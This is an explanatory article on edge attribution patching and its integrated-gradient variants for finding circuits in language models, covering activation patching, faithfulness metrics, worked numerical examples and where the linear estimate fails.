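# Edge Attribution Patching and Its Integrated-Gradient Variants

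## Circuits, edges and activation patching

Edge attribution patching (EAP) is a method for finding which internal connections of a neural network produce a given behaviour. It comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow, and researchers apply it mainly to language models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced EAP as a fast substitute for experiments that test connections one at a time. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) then combined it with integrated gradients, an older technique for explaining a network's predictions. The resulting method, EAP-IG, now has several variants.

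All these methods estimate how much the model's performance on a task would change if one connection carried the wrong signal. The estimates are useful because activation patching, which measures that change directly, takes much more compute.

### The model as a graph

A transformer, the architecture behind most present-day language models, has layers built from two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between the tokens of the prompt (words or pieces of words), while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each token separately. Every component adds its output, a vector, to a running total known as the residual stream, and every later component takes that total as its input. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write out what follows. If y₀ is the embedding of the prompt (the vectors that represent its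 tokens) and component i computes the function fᵢ, then

yᵢ = fᵢ(y₀ + y₁ + … + yᵢ₋₁)

A component's input is a plain sum with one term for each earlier component, so we can draw the model as a computational graph. The nodes are the input embedding, the attention heads, the MLPs and the output, and the edge (u, v) represents the term that node u contributes to the input of node v. Every node therefore has an edge to every node in later layers, however many layers lie between them, and heads in the same layer work in parallel and have no edges to one another. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers propose as the part of the model responsible for some behaviour.

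GPT-2 small, a 2019 model still used in much of this research, has 32,491 edges by the count of Hanna and colleagues. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, which makes 158 nodes with the input and the output. Each head uses its input to form a query and a key, which together determine which tokens it attends to, and a value, which holds what it copies from them. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) gave the query, key and value their own incoming edges, and the count of 32,491 depends on this convention. The heads then receive 31,320 edges, the MLPs 1,014 and the output 157. With a single input per head, the total would be 11,611.

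Graphs can also be finer, with a node for each neuron or each token position. Even when the nodes are only heads and MLPs, the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Bhaskar and colleagues count 3.87 million edges in CodeLlama-13B, which is about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 small.

### Prompts, metrics and six tasks

A language model does many things at once on any prompt, such as detecting that the text is English, that a name should come next, and that one name has appeared twice. To isolate one of these, researchers use a matched pair of inputs. The clean prompt elicits the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt stays as close to it as possible but changes the detail that determines the answer. In indirect object identification (IOI), the most studied task in the field, a clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to",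 which the model should continue with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Sally" corrupts the prompt by removing most of the basis for predicting "Mary" over "John". Any difference inside the model between the two runs must then come from the change of name.

The choice of prompt pair therefore determines what an experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of pairing a prompt about the country Angela Merkel leads with one about the country Joe Biden leads. This comparison will find components that distinguish the two politicians, but it will miss those that register only that the answer is a country, because they behave the same way in both runs.

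A metric then reduces the model's output to one number. The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, and a standard formula (softmax) converts the logits into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, here logit(Mary) − logit(John). Where a task has many right answers, researchers tend to use the probability difference, which is the total probability of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence needs no list of answers at all. It compares the full model's distribution P over next tokens with the distribution Q of an altered model:

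KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · log(P(t)/Q(t)), summed over all tokens t

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, so it takes a minus sign wherever higher is to mean better.

The choice among these metrics can affect the results. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference avoids this problem, but it can also rise because a patch lowers the wrong answer's logit without raising the right one's. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) still recommends the logit difference, partly because probability can fail to reveal components that hurt performance. Conmy and colleagues preferred KL divergence because they were comparing whole subgraphs with the model, and a subgraph's logit difference can exceed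 the model's own, which made their search unstable.

Hanna and colleagues tested EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks that GPT-2 small can perform. The last two columns give the full model's score on the clean and corrupted prompts.

| Task | Clean prompt and continuation | Corruption | Metric | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to" → Mary | second "John" becomes a third name | logit difference | 3.80 | 0.03 |
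| Greater-Than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" → any number above 41 | "41" becomes "01" | probability difference | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| Subject-verb agreement (SVA) | "The keys on the cabinet" → are | "keys" becomes "key" | probability difference | 0.16 | −0.16 |
| Gender-Bias | "The nurse said that" → she | "nurse" becomes "man" | logit difference | 0.88 | −3.22 |
| Capital-Country | "Tirana, the capital of" → Albania | "Tirana" becomes "Brasilia" | logit difference | 6.12 | −6.72 |
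| Hypernymy (naming the category) | "diamonds, and other" → gems | "diamonds" becomes an item of another category | probability difference | 0.21 | −0.07 |

### Patching a single edge

Activation patching replaces one activation with its value from another run. For an edge (u, v) the procedure is as follows. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the output of every node. Run it on the clean prompt and note the metric M. Then run it on the clean prompt once more, but in the sum that forms v's input, replace u's term with the stored corrupted one. Every other node still receives u's ordinary output, and everything after v recomputes in the normal way. The edge score is the resulting change:

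score(u, v) = M(clean run with edge (u, v) corrupted) − M(clean run)

A negative score means the edge helps, because corrupting it lowers the metric. Syed and colleagues rank edges by the absolute value of the score.

In a toy model, node u outputs 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted prompt, while node w outputs 2 on both. Node v doubles the sum of u and w, and the metric is the sum of all three outputs. The metric is 3 + 2 + 10 = 15 on the clean prompt and 1 + 2 + 6 = 9 on the corrupted prompt. Corrupting only the edge (u, v) lowers v to 6 and the metric to 11, a score of −4. Corrupting only the edge from u to the output lowers the metric to 13, a score of −2. Both edges out of w score zero because w outputs the same value on both prompts, and patching measures only the effect of differences between them. Removing w entirely would still lower the metric.

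Real networks can have redundancy that the toy lacks. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a component that works if either of two inputs is intact. Corrupting only one has no effect, so each looks unimportant when tested alone. Something similar happens in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, where backup heads take over part of the work when an experimenter disables the heads that normally supply the name. This problem comes from testing edges one at a time, so even a method that estimated the exact scores without error would have it.

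The more immediate problem is that exact patching needs a separate forward pass (one run of the model from input to output) for each edge. For every pair of prompts, that means 32,491 passes in GPT-2 small and 3.87 million in CodeLlama-13B, where each pass is also far slower. Syed and colleagues found that exact patching took too much compute on GPT-2 small, so they ran it only on a smaller model. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) could run it on only the two smallest of the four language models in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, and they used fewer examples than for the other methods.

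Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), by Conmy and colleagues, runs such tests as a greedy search. It works backwards from the output, corrupting each edge in turn and permanently removing it if the KL divergence from the full model rises by less than a threshold τ. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit whose output differs more from the full model's. Users still have to choose τ by hand, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) does for each model it studies. On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's edges, all of which researchers had previously found manually.

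Each ACDC test accounts for the edges already removed, so ACDC can detect some interactions that separate tests miss. But it needs a pass per edge, and it cannot run those passes in an arbitrary order. Bhaskar and colleagues timed it at 18,783 seconds, more than five hours, with 200 IOI examples on one H100 GPU. EAP, which multiplies each edge's change in activation by a gradient instead of running the test, took 21 seconds.

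### Faithfulness

Once a method has proposed a circuit, one can check whether the circuit does the job. Hanna and colleagues run the model on the clean prompt and corrupt every edge outside the circuit at the same time. Let iₑ be 1 if edge e = (u, v) belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. The input to v becomes

Σ [ iₑ · zᵤ + (1 − iₑ) · z′ᵤ ], summed over all edges e = (u, v) into v

where z′ᵤ is u's output on the corrupted prompt and zᵤ its output in the present run. With every edge in the circuit this is the ordinary clean run, and with none it amounts to the corrupted run. A circuit is faithful if the metric stays close to the full model's. Without that property, a person who studies the circuit may learn little about the model.

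zᵤ may differ from u's clean output, because u may itself have received corrupted inputs. An important edge therefore does not help a circuit that lacks the edges feeding it. In the toy model, the edge from v to the output has a score of −4 when tested alone, but a circuit containing only that edge leaves the metric at 9, because v receives corrupted terms and outputs 6. Adding the edge (u, v) raises the metric to 13.

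Raw scores differ too much between tasks to compare, so Hanna and colleagues rescale them. If m is the circuit's score, b the full model's score on clean prompts and b′ its score on corrupted ones, then

normalised faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

For IOI, b is 3.80 and b′ is 0.03. A circuit with a logit difference of 3.00 scores (3.00 − 0.03) / (3.80 − 0.03) = 0.79, which means, loosely speaking, that it recovers 79% of the behaviour.

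That reading depends heavily on the corrupted score. A circuit with a logit difference of zero favours neither answer on average. Its normalised faithfulness is −0.01 on IOI but 3.22 / 4.10 = 0.79 on Gender-Bias, where the corrupted prompts push the model strongly towards the opposite pronoun. On another task, 0.79 can mean that the circuit recovers most of the model's preference, so it is safer to compare methods within a task than to compare scores across tasks.

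Values above 1 also occur. Some attention heads lower the metric, and a circuit that leaves them out can outscore the full model. Whether that counts as success depends on the purpose, and Mueller and colleagues argue that earlier work had used one word for two aims: finding the components that help with a task, and reproducing what the model does, its harmful components included. They split faithfulness accordingly. They also remove the need to pick a single circuit size. Writing f(Cₖ) for the normalised faithfulness of a circuit that holds a proportion k of the model's edges, they define the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD):

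CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between that curve and the line at 1, and 0 is best. If one method's circuits have a faithfulness of about 0.8 at nearly every size and another's have about 1.2, both methods have a CMD of about 0.2, but the second has a much higher CPR.

Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and join the points with straight lines. Half of the area therefore comes from circuits with more than 50% of the model's edges, and only about a tenth from circuits with less than 10%. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1–2% of the edges that recover at least 85% of performance. A method that recovered no performance until its circuits had 10% of the edges, and full performance from that size up, would fail that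 test and still have a CMD of about 0.07.

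## Scoring every edge with one backward pass

EAP estimates how much patching an edge would change the metric, whereas exact patching measures each change in a separate run. EAP treats the metric as a smooth function of the signal on the edge and estimates the change from the function's slope.

### The Taylor expansion

Suppose we run the model on the clean prompt but replace u's output zᵤ with a vector e on the edge (u, v) only. The metric then depends only on e, so we can write it as g(e). Setting e to the corrupted output z′ᵤ is an exact patch, so the edge score is g(z′ᵤ) − g(zᵤ).

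A first-order Taylor expansion replaces a curve with the straight line that touches it at one point and has the same slope there. For a function of a vector, the slope becomes a gradient, which holds one number for each component of e: the rate at which the metric rises as that component increases. Expanding around the clean value gives

g(z′ᵤ) ≈ g(zᵤ) + (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇g(zᵤ)

and subtracting g(zᵤ) from both sides leaves an estimate of the edge score. The gradient with respect to one edge equals the gradient with respect to v's whole input, as explained below, so the usual form of the EAP score is

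score(u, v) ≈ (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥM

where ∇ᵥM is the gradient of the metric with respect to v's input on the clean prompt.

In the toy model from earlier, v doubles its input and the metric includes v's output, so the gradient at v's input is 2. Node u outputs 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, so the edge (u, v) scores (1 − 3) × 2 = −4. The gradient at the output is 1, so the edge from u to the output scores −2. Both estimates match exact patching because the toy model is linear. A transformer is nonlinear, so its scores are only as accurate as the linear approximation.

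Suppose the edge carries zᵤ + α(z′ᵤ − zᵤ), which moves from its clean value to its corrupted value as α rises from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the EAP score is also the derivative of the metric with respect to α at α = 0. According to *Edge attribution patching*, a documentation page for the circuit-discovery library auto_circuit, computing the scores from such derivatives gives exactly the same output as an edge-by-edge replication of EAP and runs much faster.

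### One gradient for all the edges into a node

A backward pass starts from the metric and applies the chain rule layer by layer towards the input. Training uses it to find the gradient for every weight. Along the way, it also computes gradients with respect to the model's intermediate activations, and EAP uses these gradients.

An ordinary run has no separate activation for each edge into v, since v receives only the sum. The gradient at the sum is enough, however. If any one term increases by a small vector δ, the sum increases by δ too, whichever term it was, so the effect on the metric is the same. Writing xᵥ for v's input,

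∂M/∂e = ∂M/∂xᵥ for every edge e into v

Syed and colleagues use the example of an edge from a head in layer 0 to the query input of a head in layer 1. The gradient at that query input is used to score this edge and every other edge into the same input. The scores of edges into any given input therefore differ only because of how their senders' outputs change between the two prompts.

GPT-2 small has 157 senders and 445 receiving inputs, counting three inputs for each head. So 157 difference vectors and 445 gradients are enough to score all 32,491 edges.

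The gradient must be taken at v's own input, because a change to the residual stream itself would reach the metric through v and also through every later component that reads the stream. In *Attribution Patching* (2023), the blog post that named the general technique, Nanda suggests picturing a copy of the residual stream made just before v. Only v reads the copy, and ∇ᵥM is the gradient with respect to it.

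This distinguishes an edge's score from a node's. In the toy model, raising u's output by 1 raises the metric by 3, of which 2 comes through v and 1 comes directly. Patching all of node u therefore has a score of (1 − 3) × 3 = −6, the sum of the scores of its two outgoing edges. Likewise, the scores of all the edges into v add up to the estimated effect of replacing v's entire input.

The query, key and value inputs of an attention head each need their own copy of the residual stream. The replication that auto_circuit documents reads a gradient at each of these copies, at the input of each MLP and at the end of the residual stream. Scoring the three attention inputs separately shows whether one head changes what another copies or where it attends, which a single score per pair of heads would hide. When Nanda scored the edges of the IOI task, the heads that detect the repeated name affected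 one later head mainly through its value input, and that head affected the heads that output the answer mainly through their query inputs.

Some software does not keep the three copies separate, but one can still recover the gradients. A key is the head's input times a weight matrix plus a constant, so multiplying the gradient at the key by the same matrix gives the gradient at the key's input. Layer normalisation complicates this because it rescales the residual stream before it enters each component. Nanda treated the scaling factor as fixed, which leaves out the patch's effect on that factor.

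### A worked example with two senders

Suppose node v has a two-dimensional input, and the metric's gradient with respect to that input on the clean prompt is (0.5, −0.2). Raising the first component increases the metric, and raising the second decreases it.

Sender u outputs (1, 0) on the clean prompt and (0, 1) on the corrupted one, a change of (−1, 1). Its edge scores

(−1)(0.5) + (1)(−0.2) = −0.7

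The corruption removes some of the helpful component and adds some of the harmful one. Patching this edge would therefore lower the metric by an estimated 0.7, which means the edge helps on the clean prompt.

Sender w outputs (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (2, 0) on the corrupted one, a change of (0, −1). Its edge scores

(0)(0.5) + (−1)(−0.2) = +0.2

Patching it would raise the metric by an estimated 0.2, because the corruption removes a component of w's clean output that works against the right answer. Node w also supplies 2 units of the helpful component, more than u does, but these don't affect the score because they are the same on both prompts.

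An edge can also score zero when its sender changes a lot. A change of (2, 5) gives 1.0 − 1.0 = 0, because the gain along the first component cancels the loss along the second.

Real circuits contain edges with both positive and negative scores. In the IOI circuit, name mover heads copy the right name to the output, while negative name movers push its logit down. Syed and colleagues found that the mean score, in logit difference, was −0.09 for edges leaving name movers and +0.31 for edges leaving negative name movers. Edges from heads earlier in the circuit, such as those that detect the repeated name, had mean scores close to zero, but the standard deviations were roughly 0.05 to 0.1, so individual edges still had effects in both directions. EAP therefore ranks edges by absolute value. Ranking from the most negative score upwards would leave out the negative name movers, though they are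 part of how the model does the task.

### Token positions and prompt pairs

A node has one output vector for each token, and an edge carries all of them, so patching the edge corrupts every position at once. Because the estimate is linear, its value for the whole edge is the sum of its values at each position. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, with matching roles at each position, so that subtracting one output from the other compares corresponding tokens.

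This sum can hide an important edge when the edge helps at one position and hurts at another, because the two effects cancel. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, tested how much this changes the ranking of edges for IOI on GPT-2 small. They ranked the edges once by summing scores over positions before taking absolute values, and once by taking absolute values at each position first. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed in 17.1% of their members, compared with 3.9% for lists made by a single rule from different subsets of the data.

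Summing scores across positions can also favour the wrong edges. An edge that scores 1 at each of 20 positions outranks an edge that scores 15 at one position and 0 elsewhere. When Haklay and colleagues compared the sum of absolute scores with the largest absolute score at any position, 17.5% of the top 1% of edges changed, against 3.6% in the control. They therefore developed a version of EAP that scores each position separately. This needs an extra step because the EAP formula applies only when u and v are at the same position, and attention heads move information between positions. For those connections, they recompute the head's output with one query, key or value corrupted, then multiply the change by the gradient at that output.

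Scores from single prompt pairs are noisy, so researchers average them over a dataset. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which applies EAP to a non-transformer language model, sums each edge's products over positions and vector components, then averages over prompts. Here too, researchers can take the absolute value before or after averaging. An edge that scores +0.4 on half of the pairs and −0.4 on the other half has a mean score of 0 but a mean absolute score of 0.4.

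Syed and colleagues describe averaging the absolute scores. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, do the same for nodes so that positive and negative effects on different prompts are less likely to cancel. However, the auto_circuit code, which its documentation describes as an exact replication of Syed and colleagues' implementation, sums signed scores over all prompts and uses the magnitude of the total. Signed averages show whether an edge helps or hurts overall, but they can miss edges that help on some prompts and hurt on others. Two studies that both report using EAP may therefore rank the same edges differently.

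### The procedure and its cost

The full procedure for finding a circuit with EAP is:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every node's output, z′ᵤ.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt, store every node's output, zᵤ, and compute the metric M.
3. Run a backward pass from M and store the gradient at every receiving input, ∇ᵥM.
4. For each edge, multiply z′ᵤ − zᵤ by ∇ᵥM component by component, and add up the products over components and positions.
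5. Repeat for the other prompt pairs and average the scores.
6. Sort the edges by absolute score and keep the top k as the circuit.

Scoring every edge takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, however many edges the model has. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes. Exact patching of GPT-2 small takes 32,491 forward passes, roughly 8,000 times as many.

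The work in step 4 grows with the number of edges, but it is only arithmetic on stored numbers. Nanda points out that one matrix multiplication can do it for every pair of nodes at once. In GPT-2 small, this combines 157 differences with 445 gradients, giving 69,865 products at each position. More than half of these correspond to no edge, because the sender does not come before the receiver, and can be discarded.

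The metric cannot be the KL divergence from the full model. On the clean prompt, the unpatched model matches itself, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero. The gradient there is also zero, so every edge would score zero. Syed and colleagues used task metrics such as the logit difference instead.

### From attribution patching to EAP

Ranking the parts of a network with a first-order expansion is an older idea. Kramár and colleagues trace it to papers from 2016 and 2017 on reducing the compute needed to run image-recognition networks. Atkinson and Prakash (2024) recount in *Automatic Circuit Discovery* that a 2019 method for pruning attention heads also relied on it, and that Conmy and colleagues used that method as a baseline for ACDC.

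Nanda applied the idea to activation patching at Anthropic in early 2022 and published the method the following year in a post that called it attribution patching. Most of the post is about nodes, such as the output of a head, but one section extends the method to edges under the name "direct attribution path patching". This extension computes the same product as EAP, the change in the sender's output times the gradient at the receiver's input. Nanda expected the linear approximation to be more plausible for edges than for nodes because patching one path changes the model very little. On IOI, the highest-scoring edges included some of the known connections between heads.

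The post presented attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses for more rigorous methods to test. For this purpose, missing an important component is worse than flagging an unimportant one, which a later patching experiment can rule out.

Syed, Rager and Conmy turned the edge scores into a procedure for finding circuits, named it edge attribution patching (EAP) and tested it against ACDC. According to the 2023 version of their paper, Syed and Rager began by combining attribution patching with ACDC, and Conmy advised them to score edges rather than nodes. As a result, credit for EAP varies. Hanna and colleagues, for instance, attribute it to Nanda.

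### Clean or corrupted gradient

Nanda's formula and EAP differ in where they take the gradient. Nanda ran the backward pass on the corrupted prompt and estimated the gain from patching a clean activation into that run:

(zᵤ − z′ᵤ) · ∇ᵥM, with the gradient at the corrupted prompt

EAP takes the gradient at the clean prompt and estimates the loss from patching in a corrupted activation. To compare EAP's score with Nanda's, we can reverse the sign of Nanda's, so that a negative number again means the edge helps. Both scores then multiply the same change, z′ᵤ − zᵤ, by a gradient, but the gradients come from different prompts. The scores agree if the model is linear, but not in general.

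In the worked example, the clean gradient at v was (0.5, −0.2). If the gradient at v on the corrupted prompt is (0.1, 0.3), the edge from u scores +0.2 with that gradient instead of −0.7, and the edge from w scores −0.3 instead of +0.2. Both signs change, and w now ranks above u.

Such a disagreement need not mean that either estimate is inaccurate. Nanda illustrates the difference between the two directions of patching with logical AND and OR. Let senders a and b each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. If the metric needs both, we can write it as M = ab, and if either is enough, as M = a + b − ab. The scores for each edge, with negative numbers meaning that it helps, are:

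| Metric | Gradient at the clean prompt | Gradient at the corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| AND: M = ab | −1 | 0 |
| OR: M = a + b − ab | 0 | −1 |

All four numbers match what exact patching in the corresponding direction would give. With AND, corrupting either sender in the clean run destroys the behaviour, while restoring only one in the corrupted run has no effect. With OR, corrupting only one has no effect, while restoring either brings the behaviour back. The clean gradient can therefore be used to find edges that are necessary for the behaviour when everything else is intact, and the corrupted gradient to find edges that are sufficient to restore some of it.

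Nanda says attribution patching works equally well in both directions. Kramár and colleagues also treat both as valid, but they take the gradient at the clean prompt, which has become the usual choice for EAP. Papers that define it this way include *Beyond Patching* (2026), for edges, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for whole components. Readers comparing scores across papers still have to check both the prompt used for the gradient and the sign convention. Hanna and colleagues, for example, use a loss equal to −M, which makes the score of a helpful edge positive. Reversing every sign doesn't change a ranking by absolute value, but taking the gradient at the other prompt can.

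### The comparison with ACDC

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out a circuit by hand. Two of the tasks, IOI and Greater-Than, use GPT-2 small. In the third, Docstring, a four-layer model without MLPs has to predict the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

They treated the manual circuits as ground truth and measured how well each method separated the edges in them from the rest. Suppose a manual circuit contains 100 of a model's 1,000 edges, and a method keeps 150 edges, 90 of which are in the circuit. The method's true positive rate is 90/100 = 0.90, and its false positive rate is 60/900 ≈ 0.07. Plotting these two rates against each other as the number of kept edges varies gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for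 a random one.

EAP had the highest AUC on IOI and Greater-Than, and ACDC with KL divergence had the highest on Docstring. Syed and colleagues also ran ACDC with the same task metrics as EAP, but that version did not come first on any of the three tasks.

They found the overall result surprising, because EAP only approximates the patching that ACDC carries out. Unusual accuracy cannot explain the result, since the EAP scores on Docstring matched exact patching scores only loosely. ACDC also remained useful, since running it on the edges that EAP had kept did better on Docstring than EAP alone.

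EAP can still rank edges well because most of the model's edges score very close to zero, so even rough estimates are enough to set the large ones apart. On IOI, only six edges outside the manual circuit scored beyond ±0.25, and the scores of circuit edges had a standard deviation of 0.14, about 17 times the 0.008 for other edges. That ratio was about 12 on Greater-Than but only about 4 on Docstring, where EAP lost.

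The 2023 version of the paper also concluded that EAP outperformed all previous methods, reasoning that ACDC had already beaten the others. This conclusion has weaker support than the direct comparison between EAP and ACDC. Syed and colleagues did not run subnetwork probing themselves, an older method that uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep. Atkinson and Prakash report that subnetwork probing had an AUC of 0.692 across all the tasks in Conmy and colleagues' evaluation, while ACDC had 0.596.

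They also acknowledge that circuits found by hand are an imperfect standard, which adds noise to every AUC. If the model uses an edge that the human analysts missed, finding it counts as a false positive. The test also cannot be run on behaviours that nobody has traced by hand, where an automatic method would be most useful.

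## Where the linear estimate goes wrong

EAP's estimate is reliable when the metric changes at a steady rate as an edge moves from its clean value to its corrupted one. In the AND and OR examples, the clean gradient gave the right score for a patch into the clean run. For other functions, the clean gradient can give the wrong score even for this kind of patch, because the slope changes along the way or several effects nearly cancel.

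### A flat metric at the clean prompt

Suppose an edge carries a single number z, which is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the metric is M = min(2z, 1). The metric rises with a slope of 2 until z reaches 0.5, then stays at 1. Patching the edge lowers M from 1 to 0, so the true score is −1. The two possible estimates are:

clean gradient: (0 − 1) × 0 = 0

corrupted gradient: (0 − 1) × 2 = −2

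The gradient on the clean prompt is zero because a small decrease in z leaves the metric at 1. EAP would therefore rank this edge among the least important, although corrupting it removes the whole effect. The gradient on the corrupted prompt gives an estimate with the right sign but twice the true size, because it extends the slope past the point where the curve levels off. EAP-IG deals with both errors by averaging gradients along the path between the two prompts.

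A region is saturated if the metric barely responds to an activation there. Nanda lists several places where this happens in a transformer: an attention weight close to 0 or 1, an MLP neuron with a strongly negative input, and the log probability of a token that the model already considers nearly certain. The last of these can affect every edge at once. The derivative of log p with respect to the token's own logit is 1 − p, which is 0.5 when p is 0.5 but only 0.01 when p is 0.99. On a single prompt, this may shrink all the scores without changing their order much, but prompts where the model is confident then count for less in an average over the dataset. The logit difference avoids this problem because it is computed before the softmax.

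Estimates that use Nanda's corrupted gradient are too large for activations that become saturated only after the patch, but follow-up experiments can correct these overestimates. EAP uses the clean gradient, which gives the same activations scores near zero, so a researcher who tests only the high-scoring edges will miss them.

### KL divergence

The KL divergence from the clean model is also flat at the clean prompt, where it is at its minimum, so EAP cannot use it. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the clean model gives the right one a probability of 0.8. Patching one edge lowers this to 0.6, a divergence of 0.092, and patching another lowers it to 0.7, a divergence of 0.026. Exact patching ranks the first edge above the second, but EAP scores both at zero. Halving the shift in probability reduces the divergence to a little over a quarter because, near the minimum, the divergence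 depends mainly on the square of the change, which a first-order estimate leaves out.

ACDC can use KL divergence because it measures the change directly, without a gradient. A gradient method can use it too if it takes gradients at points other than the clean prompt, as Hanna and colleagues do with EAP-IG. But KL divergence is never negative, so it doesn't show whether an edge helps or hurts. In the two-token example, a patch that raises the right answer's probability to 0.9 has a divergence of 0.044, positive like the other two. *Beyond Patching* warns that EAP-IG with KL divergence can sometimes omit important components that work against the right answer.

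### Saturated attention

An attention head computes a score for each token from a query and a key, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. If only one score changes, that token's weight follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends.

Suppose the clean prompt puts a token at 6 on this curve, where its weight is 0.998, and a corrupted key moves it to 0, where its weight is 0.5. The true change in weight is −0.498. The slope at the clean point is about 0.0025, so the linear estimate is −6 × 0.0025 = −0.015, which is too small by a factor of more than 30. The slope at the corrupted point is 0.25, which gives an estimate of −1.5. This change is impossible because the weight must lie between 0 and 1.

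Kramár and colleagues found signs of this problem in the language model Pythia-12B. Many of the nodes that attribution patching wrongly ranked low were queries and keys whose patches substantially changed the attention weights.

Attention can also be flat when no token has a weight close to 1. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a head that gives two tokens a weight of 0.5 each and a third almost none. Their values are 1, 1 and 0, so the head outputs 1. Lowering the first token's score shifts weight to the second, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. The gradient is therefore close to zero for both scores.

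For a patch that lowers only one score, exact patching would also give zero. This is the redundancy problem from earlier, inside a single head. But a patch that lowers both scores far enough moves the weight to the third token, and the output falls to 0. Exact patching measures that fall, but the linear estimate misses it because it adds two gradients near zero.

### Curvature between the prompts

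A gradient can also be large and still mislead, if the slope changes between the clean and corrupted values. The next term of the Taylor expansion gives the leading part of the error:

true effect − linear estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here δ is the change in the activation and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes.

Multiplication is one source of curvature. In an example from Edin and colleagues, an input X = 3 produces a query 4X = 12 and a key 5X = 15, whose product is 20X² = 180. Replacing X with 0 changes the product by −180. The gradient at X = 3 is 120, so the linear estimate is −3 × 120 = −360, twice the true change. The second derivative is 40, so the second-order term is ½ × (−3)² × 40 = 180, and adding it to the linear estimate gives the true change of −180 exactly.

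EAP avoids this error because the query and the key have separate incoming edges. Corrupting only the query's edge changes the product by −180, and the estimate is also −180, because the product is linear in the query when the key is fixed. The same holds for the key's edge. Both scores are correct, but they sum to −360, while corrupting both edges together changes the product by only −180. So even exact edge scores need not add up to the effect of corrupting several edges at once.

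*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses the second-order term to detect and correct errors in the scores of individual components. Its reliability score divides the size of that term by the size of the linear estimate. The score is 0.5 in the query-key example, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Adding the second-order term to the linear estimate requires one more backward pass. A version that splits the change into five steps, recomputing the gradient and curvature at each step, reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

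Each edge has its own δ, so correcting every edge in GPT-2 small would take about 32,491 extra backward passes for each prompt pair, and EAP would lose its speed advantage. The single-step correction also fails on M = min(2z, 1), where the second derivative is zero at both ends. At the corrupted end the reliability score is 0, which suggests a trustworthy estimate, but the estimate is twice the true effect. Zhang and Wang's error bounds assume a smooth metric, and M has a corner. Rounding the corner would satisfy the assumption but leave both ends almost straight, so a method has to take gradients at points in between to detect the bend.

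### Cancellation between paths

A component can affect the metric directly, through what it adds to the output, and indirectly, by changing what later components do. If the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in one can produce a large relative error in the total.

Suppose patching a node has a direct effect of +1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, for a total of +0.10. If the linear estimate gets the direct effect right but overstates the indirect effect by 10%, at −0.99, the estimated total is +0.01, a tenth of the true effect. The node may then drop far down the ranking. This can happen even if no part of the network is saturated.

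The same can happen to an edge. Patching (u, v) changes v's output, which may then affect the metric through several paths with opposite signs.

### How large the errors are

Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with exact patching scores for the edges of the Docstring model. The correlation was weak, with an R² of 0.27. The fitted line had a slope of 0.531, and they concluded that EAP overestimates the importance of effects by about a factor of two.

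The slope alone does not support that conclusion. When two sets of scores have the same spread, the slope of the fitted line equals their correlation, which here is √0.27 ≈ 0.52. A correlation this weak would therefore produce a slope close to the observed 0.531 even without any general doubling. If EAP exactly doubled every score, R² would be 1, not 0.27.

The outliers give clearer evidence of overestimation. Syed and colleagues took three edges with large errors and gradually moved each one from its clean to its corrupted value, recording the metric along the way. The curves were concave, meaning their slope kept decreasing. For one edge, the full patch raised the logit difference slightly, but the curve was much steeper at the start, so EAP predicted a larger rise. All three edges came from the embeddings. Syed and colleagues suggest that a weighted average of two embeddings is an abnormal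 input for the model, and that edges between other components do not have this problem.

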